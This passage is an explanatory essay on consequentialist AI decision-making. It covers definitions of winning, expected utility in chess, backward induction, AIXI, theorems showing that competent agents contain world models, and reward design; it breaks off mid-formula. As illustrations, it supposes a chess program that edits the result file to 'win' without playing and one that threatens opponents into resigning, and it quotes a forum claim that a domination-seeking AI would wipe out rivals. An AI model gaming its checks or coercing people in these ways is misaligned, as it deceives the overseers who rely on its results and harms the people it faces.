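# Must an intelligent goal-pursuing system define winning, and how would a consequentialist AI choose its actions?

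## What "winning" means for a machine that pursues goals

A consequentialist system selects its actions because of the results it predicts for them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety use the term for anything from a narrow program to a hypothetical machine that plans in the world at large. The usual small example is a chess program that searches many moves ahead. It plays a move because of the positions it predicts will follow from that move and its opponent's replies. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment theory, therefore counts the program as a consequentialist within the limits of the board. People also plan this way across domains. In Arbital's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

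Suppose someone builds such a program and tells it to "win at chess". Success could mean that the program delivers checkmate, that its opponent resigns, or that the computer running the match writes "won" in a result file. In an ordinary game the difference hardly matters, so nobody specifies which one the instruction means. It matters once the program has options that a player at a board lacks. If only checkmate counts, the program gains nothing from a resignation and would do better to keep a discouraged opponent playing. If resignations count, anything that makes opponents resign is worth trying, including threats. If the result file counts and the program can edit it, the program can succeed without playing chess.

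### Ends, rivals and tests

A second ambiguity in "winning" is whose standard applies. It came up in LessWrong readers' comments on the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser directed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (machines able to learn and act across many domains). Ben Goertzel chaired Novamente, a company trying to build such a machine.

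One commenter predicted that if people create several very powerful AIs, the one still around after a few years will be the one that wanted to win. Somebody asked whether an AI was guaranteed to want to win. Another reader argued that winning means achieving whatever ends the AI wants, so an AI that wants nothing cannot succeed and is therefore not intelligent. An objector replied that this was not quite right, because the thread had been using "win" to mean both satisfying one's goals and dominating others, and one can imagine a set-up in which an AI without explicit goals defeats an AI that has them. The objector added that someone defending the definition could still say afterwards that having explicit goals was irrational in that set-up. The commenter who started the thread then made a narrower claim, that an AI with domination among its goals will tend to wipe out those with no drive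 to win.

The argument that a system without wants cannot be intelligent is valid if intelligence means success at one's goals, but Goertzel and Muehlhauser had already disagreed about whether it does. Goertzel had long described intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". On that view the content of the goal does not matter, so a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would qualify. But he held the definition provisionally, and thought the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid in some sense that his definition could not express. Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization" and, later in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, called it merely a stipulated definition that he would happily swap for another. The commenter's conclusion therefore depends on how intelligence is defined, and an engineer can learn very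 little from it about which machines are possible.

It also leaves "wants" unexplained. The objector brought up a bacterium whose operation results in more bacteria. Does it have goals? A human can introspect on a goal and a bacterium cannot, and whether that difference matters depends on what one needs the word for. (The slogan that rationality is systematized winning relies on the same goal-satisfying sense, and *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* warns that it tends to shrink in use to "rationality is winning", although people also win by copying their neighbours and working hard.)

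Beating rivals is easier to measure. Chess rating lists use Elo ratings, in which only the gap between two players matters. A player rated $d$ points above another should take a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the points, with a draw worth half. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for the program Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, as of 19 April 2026, so Stockfish should take about 77% of the points between them. These ratings depend only on results and don't describe what goes on inside either program, so they are a fair way to test the objector's imagined set-up.

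In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) came close to directly comparing a player that scores the results of its moves with one that doesn't. They ran a tournament, with 400 games for each pairing, that included cut-down versions of Leela and of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned by playing itself. Each cut-down version did no search and used only one of its program's two networks. A policy network takes in a position and outputs a move. A value network estimates who is likely to win from a position, so a player built on it can score the position after each legal move and pick the best. Leela's policy network, which chose moves without scoring their results, earned a rating of 2292, while AlphaZero's value network earned 1992. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 300-point lead is expected to take about 85% of the points.

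This supports the objector, though less than it seems to. Leela is the stronger program overall, and within each program the value network is stronger than the policy network. Leela's value network reached 2418, while AlphaZero's policy network reached only 1777. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's policy network learned to predict which moves a search would examine most, and that estimates of who was winning guided that search. Its training therefore included a standard of success, even if the finished player never uses one. Something goal-like may also happen inside the network, since *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that it has learned to look ahead in certain positions.

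Winning can also mean scoring well on someone else's test, though the tester's standard may not match the player's goals or its record against opponents. For example, Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network reproduced the entire listed solution. Sandmann and colleagues used the same puzzles but also accepted a line that ended in checkmate. A network that found an unlisted mate would fail the first test but pass the second.

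*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a larger example, a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player is given no instructions or objective, so it must work out from play what ends a level. The score depends both on finishing levels and on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, so a system that finishes by trying everything does badly. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1% on games that people could solve. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning between turns. With those features and at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

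A machine can therefore work out what counts as winning without being told, and then win efficiently. But the foundation's designers did set a win condition for every level, and ARC Prize itself notes that the games' goals are closed-ended, unlike the real world. Astra's score is evidence that a system can discover a win condition someone has hidden, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if nobody had set one.

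### Terms for the parts

An *outcome* is whatever the system's choices are judged by. In the chess case, it could be the final position, the whole course of the game, or the contents of the result file. The instruction "win at chess" was a problem because it did not specify which. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the system may meet. In chess, it assigns a move to every position. A *world model* is what the system uses to predict the results of an action. In chess, it consists of the rules and a forecast of how the opponent will reply.

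A *measure of success*, the general term for a definition of winning, is whatever ranks or scores outcomes for the system. A ranking alone qualifies, such as win above draw above loss. A *utility function* is a measure of success that gives each outcome a number, so that the system can compare gambles as well as certainties. Suppose a player can either force a draw or try a risky attack that wins half the time and loses the other half. The better choice depends on how far a win stands above a draw and a draw above a loss, which the ranking doesn't specify. According to Arbital, forecasts are usually uncertain, so a coherent agent needs a utility function and not just an ordering.

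*Reward* is a number that a learning system receives during training or operation. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a method for playing ARC-AGI-3, writes it as

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ the action the player takes, and $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows. The player receives the numbers $r_t$ but never sees the rule $R$ that generates them. This is why reward and utility need separate names. Reward arrives from outside. What a system comes to pursue is a product of its learning, and that might be $R$, or it might be something that happened to accompany high reward in the situations it met.

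In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Here, "consequentialist" describes how choices are made, not whether they are moral. A consequentialist system need not hold any view about right and wrong, and its measure of success could be checkmates or paperclips. A person who rejects consequentialist ethics will still choose some actions for their results, as in Arbital's example of going to the airport in order to be in Oxford later.

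### Four questions inside one

"Must an intelligent goal-pursuing system define winning?" could mean any of these:

1. Must a designer write down a measure of success?
2. Must the system represent one somewhere in its workings?
3. Must its behaviour fit one, whatever is or is not inside?
4. Must that measure be the one its designers or users intended?

People who argue about the title question often answer one of these and take themselves to have answered another.

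It can be unclear even whether a designer wrote down a measure of winning. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks purely to predict which move Stockfish would pick in a given position. Nobody gave those networks a scale of better and worse results, but they learned from moves that Stockfish had chosen using such a scale. Whether a designer supplied the measure therefore depends on how far back one looks. ARC-AGI-3 raises a different difficulty because it defines what counts as winning but doesn't tell the player.

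A system can represent winning without acting to achieve it, and it can act as if it is trying to win without representing winning. Arbital describes a learning system that plays the video game Pong and may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, but simply repeat whatever won before. While the game stays the same, an observer can predict its moves well by assuming that it is trying to win, even though it does not forecast a win. Arbital calls such a system pseudoconsequentialist.

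Leela is the opposite case. Sandmann and colleagues tracked which move its policy network favoured at each layer, and found many puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles; nearly the same filters yielded 23,601 that the network solved. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity away from the preference for safe play that appears in its later layers, it recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. These failures were selected for study, and the complete engine adds a search that the network alone lacks, so the figures don't measure how often Leela errs in a real game. Still, in these positions the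 network represents a usable measure of success alongside the part that picks the move, but doesn't pick the move by that measure.

Arguments that intelligence requires consistent choice are about whether a system's behaviour fits some measure, and they could succeed even if no designer ever wrote that measure down. Goertzel doubted that a highly intelligent real-world system could be driven strictly by explicit goals, because he thought pursuing them takes a lot of computation compared with other intelligent processes. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he was right, such a system's behaviour might still fit a single measure.

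The program that edits the result file also bears on the intended measure. Its designer wrote down a measure ("the file reads won"), the program represents that measure, and its behaviour fits it perfectly. It has achieved its goal and passed the organisers' check without beating anybody at chess. Under Muehlhauser's stipulated definition, the oddness of that goal does not count against the program's intelligence, but Goertzel was looking for a definition under which it might.

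## How a consequentialist system chooses an action

To choose a move, a consequentialist chess program lists the legal moves, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes by its measure of success, and plays a move based on the scores. It then observes the opponent's reply and repeats these steps from the new position.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the loop in a form that covers robots and software as well as game players. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, and the system receives an observation $o_t$ that may show only part of it. The system keeps a history of what it has observed and done, $h_t=(o_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},o_t)$, and draws its next action from a policy,

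$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t,g),$$

where $g$ is the task. The action changes the state, a new observation arrives, and the history grows by a step. Zhu assumes that somebody hands the system its task, whereas the system must work out from its history what sort of environment it is in.

### One decision

Suppose the program has narrowed its choice to two lines of play, a safe one and a sharp one (chess players call a line sharp when it is aggressive and risky for both sides). Its world model gives these forecasts:

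| Line | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Sharp | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. For each action $a$, the system multiplies the probability of each outcome $x$ by that outcome's utility and adds up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,U(x).$$

Let a win have utility 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, as in tournament scoring. The two lines then score

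$$EU(\text{safe})=0.10\times1+0.85\times0.5+0.05\times0=0.525,$$

$$EU(\text{sharp})=0.42\times1+0.10\times0.5+0.48\times0=0.47.$$

So the program plays safe, even though the sharp line is more than four times as likely to win. There is no separate taste for caution in the calculation. The safe line comes out ahead because it nearly always earns at least half a point, and a different value for a draw could reverse the choice. (Taking the highest score is also only one possible choice rule.)

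A different forecast could also reverse the choice. If the program analyzed the sharp line further and shifted six percentage points of probability from loss to win, that line would score 0.53 and the program would attack. An observer who saw only the two games might conclude that the program had become more ambitious, even though only its forecast for one position had changed.

### Several moves ahead

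The sharp line's row in the table summarizes a lot of future play, including choices the program has yet to make. The program fills in such a row by working backwards from the end.

Say the sharp line starts with a sacrifice, which the opponent will accept with probability 60% and decline with probability 40%. After an acceptance, the program must either press its attack, which wins half the time and loses half the time, or retreat, with a 10% chance of winning, 60% of drawing and 30% of losing. Pressing on scores 0.5 and retreating 0.4, so it would press on. After a refusal, its best continuation wins 30% of the time, draws 25% and loses 45%, which scores 0.425. Now it can go back to the sacrifice and score that:

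$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.425=0.47.$$

This is the same figure as before, and the chances of winning, drawing and losing also match the table. But the figure is right only if the program will actually press the attack later. A program that would retreat instead should score the sacrifice at 0.41.

This procedure is backward induction. Zhu traces it to the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which breaks one large planning problem into a series of small ones. When only the final result counts, the value of a state $s$ is

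$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that might come next. Finished games get their values straight from the measure of success, and every earlier position gets its value from the positions after it.

Many chess programs use minimax, which scores each move by the opponent's strongest reply instead of putting probabilities on the replies. Here the strongest reply is to decline the sacrifice, so the sacrifice scores only 0.425.

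No program can work backwards from the end of every possible chess game. A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten half-moves ahead means considering nearly three quadrillion sequences. Programs therefore stop searching early and apply an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without playing it out. Leela and AlphaZero use value networks for this. The search then works backwards from these estimates as if they were final results.

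Programs also skip branches that cannot affect the choice. Suppose a minimax program has scored the safe line at 0.525 and then finds that the opponent can hold the sharp line to 0.425 by declining the sacrifice. It can drop the sacrifice without working out what happens if the opponent accepts, because the sharp line is already worse than the safe one. This technique, called alpha-beta pruning, shortens the search without changing which move the program picks. Stopping the search early, however, can change the move. If the search stops after the program captures a pawn but before the opponent recaptures with a winning attack, the capture looks like a free gain. Programs reduce this risk by searching further in positions where captures or checks are pending.

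These programs also make a new plan every turn. Engineers use the same approach to control machinery and call it model predictive control. Zhu describes it as planning over a limited number of steps, carrying out only the first action, and planning again with updated information. A mistaken forecast about move ten then does less damage, because the program will have replanned several times before reaching it.

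New observations can also change the system's estimates of things it can't see, such as its opponent's skill in a board game. Suppose the program starts with equal odds that its opponent is a good or bad defender, and that a good defender would find a certain difficult reply 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. After seeing that reply, the program should raise the probability that its opponent is a good defender from 50% to 80%, and give a lower value to any attack that relies on the opponent's mistakes.

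### An ideal planner that no computer can run

How far could one take this with unlimited computing power? In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter answered with AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment beyond the assumption that some computer program could generate it. AIXI considers every such program. At each step it receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and it picks its action by

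$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum covers every program $q$ that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight and simpler environments count for more. The sum excludes programs that contradict what AIXI has already observed. The alternating maximums and sums perform the same backward induction as in the chess example, working from a final step $m$ back to the present.

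Nobody can build AIXI, because no procedure can determine in general what an arbitrary program will output, or whether it will output anything more. The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in, and no language is uniquely correct. As an ideal, though, AIXI separates learning about the environment from having a goal. It learns about its environment starting from almost nothing, but Hutter's formula fixes its goal in advance as the total reward it receives.

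### Planning backwards, and behaviour that only looks planned

A planner can also work backward from the desired outcome, which Arbital calls backward chaining. It identifies an earlier event that would bring about the outcome, then does the same for that event, and continues until it reaches something it can do now. For example, a chess player may see that the queen could give checkmate on h7 if a knight on f6 weren't guarding that square, and work back to capturing the knight with a bishop. Forward search would eventually find the same capture, but only after examining many moves that have nothing to do with h7. Backward chaining still depends on forecasts, since the player has to predict that the queen will give mate once the knight is gone.

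Behaviour can look planned when nothing has planned it. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism, and its examples include the Pong player that repeats whatever won before and a rat that has learned a maze. The rat's turns once led to food, which reinforced them, and they lead to food again if the maze hasn't changed. Natural selection does something similar over millions of years. It is roughly true that spiders weave webs in order to catch prey, but they inherited this behaviour from ancestors whose genes built useful webs, and no part of that process involved predicting that a web would catch a fly.

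Changing the environment can show the difference. Arbital gives the example of birth control: natural selection shaped human desires when sex tended to produce children, and those desires did not adjust when people found a way to have sex without having children. Similarly, a rat running on habit will turn left into a newly blocked passage, while a rat that plans with an up-to-date map of the maze will go round. The test isn't perfect, because a planner with an outdated map will also walk into the wall. But correcting the planner's map is enough to correct its behaviour, without new rewards or another generation.

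Engineers face this choice when they train a system. Zhu distinguishes model-based reinforcement learning, which uses a predictive model to plan or to improve a policy, from model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy or value estimates directly from experience. A third approach, behaviour cloning, trains a system to copy demonstrated actions. Its weakness resembles the rat's. The system learns from situations the demonstrator encountered, but in use it faces situations its own actions have produced. A small error can lead to a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where the system is more likely to make another error.

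### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

An observer who knows that a player chooses moves for their results can predict the outcome without being able to predict the moves. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For example, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can be nearly certain of losing while having little idea what the opponent will play next. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91% of the points, a figure that depends only on the ratings.

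Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play those moves and would be just as strong. Predicting the result requires knowing only that the player is trying to win at chess and is better than its opponent at finding winning moves. Both conditions matter. If an extremely capable program aims instead to change the file that records the result, a prediction that it will deliver checkmate will be wrong.

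Arbital argues that the assumption that a chess program plays to win predicts its moves better as the program gets stronger. Describing a weak program as tending to push its pawns or seize the centre would sometimes predict its moves better than assuming it plays to win. For a strongly superhuman program, no such description should predict its moves better than "it makes the moves that win".

A reader who commented on the Arbital entry was unsure of its claim. The reader imagined two superhuman chess programs, one as daring as Mikhail Tal and the other as cautious as Tigran Petrosian, both world champions of the last century, and asked whether the claim would be refuted if an expert could reliably tell from a game which was which. It would not necessarily be refuted, because many positions offer several moves that are about equally good, and a program's style can decide between them without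 weakening its play. The claim would be in doubt only if the daring program stayed daring where that lost points, which would be a weakness an opponent could exploit.

### Whether a capable system needs forecasts

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, even if habits can stand in for planning, a system with one broad kind of competence must have a predictive model of the world. Their result limits a 1991 argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that intelligent behaviour can come from direct interaction with the world, with no internal model of it.

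Their agents are goal-conditioned, meaning the policy takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. The unknowns are the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Goals consist of simple requirements, such as reaching a state at the next step or at some later time, chained in order or joined with "or". In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

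The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. For example, if a perfect agent would achieve such a goal 50% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Theorem 1 then states that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can extract an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

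$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0 up to depth 51, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50}=0.1$, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a failure rate of 0.5, the estimate would still be within about 0.14 of the true probability.

The proof gets this information from how the agent chooses between bets. Imagine a robot that pushes a stiff door, which opens with some fixed probability and then swings shut. The goal is to press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 25 pushes, or to press a right-hand button and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely result. As $k$ increases, the robot switches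 from the right button to the left, and the value of $k$ at which it switches shows roughly how often it "expects" the door to open. For a door that opens half the time, a perfect agent switches at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. Each push takes two sub-goals and the button press takes one, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51.

An agent can be very capable by this standard without having learned much about unlikely accidents. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound for the same perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

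Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they increased each agent's training experience from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error in the recovered probabilities at depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but because these agents already planned with an explicit learned model, it provides no evidence that agents trained without one will acquire it.

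The conclusion is the opposite for agents that pursue only immediate results. Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is optimal for every goal to be met at the next step, we can't infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its policy. Such an agent has to identify which action makes the goal most likely, but not how likely. A chess program that pursued only an immediate win would need to rank the sharp line above the safe one, but it wouldn't need the figures 42% and 10%. It would need such figures when it had to weigh one chain of events against another.

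### How far the theorem reaches

Real systems rarely see everything, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that knew nothing could do at least half as well as a perfect one by tossing a coin for every bet. The guarantee also gets weaker. For the even-odds transition with 25 attempts and no failures, the error bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

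The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states of the world and set no time limit. An agent can therefore act at random and eventually make all the required attempts. It needs knowledge only for the opening bet. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. Goals phrased in terms of what the agent observes might also make it false: if everything looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing any of the probabilities. It is therefore still an open question whether the result holds for a robot in an unlit building that is told to reach something it will recognise as the exit.

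Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and its policy depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it fails more often. They propose certifying an agent's forecasts one transition at a time instead. A web assistant, for example, might have a reliable model of the checkout page and a poor one of everything else. Their result limits what "general" can mean, but it weakens the theorem less than it may seem to, because Richens and colleagues need good performance only on a small family of bets for each transition. They state the condition for all goals up to a given depth for simplicity.

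The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses that model when it acts. So a very large collection of habits that worked well enough across enough goals would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own. Every bet in the proof is a goal given to the agent by somebody else, and the agent passes by responding well to each one. A machine that did nothing until it received an instruction, and had no preference about which instruction came, could meet the definition perfectly. The theorem therefore supports the claim that broad competence over many steps requires forecasts, but leaves open whether it requires the system to have its own definition of winning.

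*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers world models from an agent's value estimates, which are its predictions of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Estimates for a single goal may not be enough to determine the model. In a maze where only the exit earns a reward, for example, the estimates depend on the distance to the exit, so they are the same for two places equally far from it. Using more goals removes the ambiguity. In environments with chance events, the paper's guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

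In their experiments, far fewer goals were sometimes enough. With four goals, they extracted an accurate model from an agent controlling a simulated robot arm. The agent had trained only on reaching positions, yet a new policy trained entirely inside the extracted model came close to the best possible performance at reaching particular speeds. In another task, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, they trained some agents on position goals and others on velocity goals, and recovered nearly identical models from both. Someone who had only the recovered model could predict what the car would do under any push, but could not tell which kind of goal the agent had trained on.

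## What a measure of success has to specify

Two chess programs with identical forecasts can still play different moves. Suppose both rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and both are choosing between a sharp line that wins more often and a safe line that loses less often. The ranking would be enough to choose if one line were at least as likely both to win and to avoid defeat. Since neither is, each program also needs a value for a draw relative to a win and a loss, and the two programs can use different values.

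Give a win the value 1, a loss 0 and a draw $u$. With the forecasts in the earlier table,

$$EU(\text{safe})=0.10+0.85u,\qquad EU(\text{sharp})=0.42+0.10u,$$

and the lines tie when $0.75u=0.32$, which makes $u$ about 0.43. If a draw is worth more than that, the safe line is better. The program played safe earlier because ordinary tournament scoring sets $u$ at 0.5. Some tournaments have borrowed football's scoring, with three points for a win and one for a draw. That sets $u$ at a third, and the sharp line comes out ahead by 0.45 to 0.38. A player who must win the last game to take the title gains nothing from a draw, and the sharp line leads by 0.42 to 0.10. If a draw is enough for the title, the safe line leads by 0.95 to 0.52.

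A player who values a draw at $u = 0.43$ is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 43% chance of winning and a 57% chance of losing. Scoring a loss as 100, a draw as 143 and a win as 200 would produce the same choices, because only the draw's relative position matters, and it would still lie 43% of the way from a loss to a win.

### The chance of winning and the size of the win

People may also care how big a win is. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go, by half a point in their first game, according to Google's press release *Day 1* (2017). VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explaining after the game that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin, so it takes whatever path it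 estimates to be most certain.

AlphaGo's training fits this explanation. DeepMind improved the policy network through self-play, adjusting it towards winning, and trained the value network to predict who would win. Such a program would choose a move that wins 99% of the time, nearly always by half a point, over one that wins 95% of the time, usually by twenty. Once it has a secure lead, many moves have almost the same chance of winning, and it has no reason to prefer the ones that keep more points.

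This makes the margin a poor guide to AlphaGo's strength. Andy Okun, who reported from the event in Wuzhen, describes a talk in which DeepMind's David Silver expressed AlphaGo's strength in handicap stones, the extra stones that the weaker side gets at the start. Silver warned that these figures might not convert into human handicaps. Professional players suggested this was because AlphaGo might play slackly with a three-stone advantage and let its opponent catch up.

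### Histories, deadlines and delays

If a measure of success in chess scores only the final position, a win in twenty moves counts the same as a win in two hundred, and a fair win counts the same as one gained by distracting the opponent. A measure that scores the whole history of the game can score these wins differently. A designer can also score the actions themselves, for example by subtracting points whenever the program gives up its queen.

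Luck complicates the scoring of histories. Suppose the program plays the sharp line and wins only because its opponent blunders. The game is worth 1 based on what happened, but the decision was worth 0.47 based on what could have happened. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a preference between bare histories doesn't settle which of these to use. To judge a history in which the system risked disaster and escaped, one has to assume something about how it would have behaved in the disaster.

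The measure must also specify when the counting stops. Suppose a program plays one game a day and expects half a point from each. It could instead forfeit ten games to analyse its past play, and then expect a full point a day. If the season ends on day 15, playing on earns 7.5 points and studying earns 5. By day 20 the plans are level, and after that studying stays ahead. If the games never end, both totals grow without limit, so we can't simply compare them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) prefers whichever policy's total is at least as high from some date onwards, which favours studying. This rule doesn't rank two policies that keep exchanging the lead for ever.

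Discounting is another way to compare endless plans. The program counts the first day's points in full, multiplies the second day's by a number $\gamma$ below 1, the third day's by $\gamma^2$, and so on. Studying is then better only if $\gamma^{10}>1/2$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.933. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the program would never stop to study, no matter how many years of better play would follow.

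Pitis shows that a constant discount cannot represent some preferences that look reasonable. In the example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but can't climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50, and routes that include jumps have their own values. Pitis chooses a constant discount and works out the rewards that would give the high path and the routes with jumps their correct values. Those rewards make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one, and no other constant discount corrects this. Pitis instead lets the discount depend on the state and the action. It may even exceed 1 for a while, provided that the distant future eventually counts for less. A variable discount could be useful in chess, where delay hurts a player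 while the clock is running but not during an adjournment.

A designer also has to decide how to score doing nothing. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a goal square and a square on fire. If the task is just to reach the goal as quickly as possible, a robot that walks into the fire and a robot that never leaves the start have both failed, and the task gives no reason to prefer the idle one.

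A designer can also set the value of inaction by accident. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and its designer subtracts 0.01 per move to discourage needless moves. With 60 moves to go and even odds of winning or losing, its expected reward is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$ if it plays on and 0 if it resigns, so it resigns. If it couldn't resign, the same penalty would only make it try to finish sooner. Although adding a constant to the utility of every outcome changes no choices, adding one to the reward for every step changes how long the system will try to keep the game going.

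### Several aims at once

Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designer could weight each aim and add up the results, which means deciding how many minutes of delay are worth a given reduction in risk. If that is hard, the designer may prefer to maximise one aim and set a limit on another.

A limit on an average can make a choice depend on cases the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a team tells its chess program to maximise its chance of winning while keeping its chance of losing at or below 25%. The sharp line of play loses 48% of the time, so the program chooses a safe line. Now suppose there is an even chance that the opponent won't turn up, in which case the program wins by default. Planning the sharp line now gives the program a 71% chance of winning overall and a 24% chance of losing, which is within the limit. Planning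 the safe line gives it only a 55% chance of winning overall. The program should therefore plan the sharp line, even though the possible default has no bearing on how the lines compare if the game takes place.

No fixed values for a win, a draw and a loss would produce both of these choices. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can violate independence, one of the standard conditions for having a utility function. The team's rule could still be sensible, since the team may care about its record over a season. In that case, it could score whole seasons and penalize any in which it lost more than a quarter of its games.

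Giving one goal strict priority over another also avoids setting an exchange rate between them. A taxi might refuse any extra risk of injury, however much time it would save. But two options rarely have exactly the same forecast risk, so punctuality would hardly ever affect what the taxi did.

### Can summed reward express every goal?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, so a designer can't teach it a goal that reward can't express. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, no such goals exist, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

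The hypothesis is almost trivial if the reward may depend on the whole past. Start with any utility function $u$ over histories and, after each step $t$, pay the system the change in utility,

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h),$$

where $h$ is the history before that step. The payments add up to the utility of the complete history, measured from its starting value. But whoever makes the payments has to remember everything that has happened. Designers therefore normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

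Bowling and colleagues prove which goals a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must meet the four standard conditions for having a utility function, and one further condition, which allows the utility of a history to split into its first step and the rest:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le1.$$

The step $t$ can earn a reward itself and reduce the importance of what follows, but it can't reverse which of two continuations is preferred. The theorem also sets the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, at zero. A designer can therefore rescale the rewards but can't add a constant to them, as the program that resigned to avoid making more moves illustrates.

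Abel and colleagues had already found a goal that fails the further condition. Their example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Imagine a chess program that plays alternately as White and as Black. Its coach wants it to play sharp with one colour and safe with the other, and doesn't care which way round. Let the rewards for playing sharp and safe be $w_1$ and $w_2$ as White, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ as Black. Over a pair of games, the two policies that the coach would accept earn

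$$w_1+b_2\quad\text{and}\quad w_2+b_1,$$

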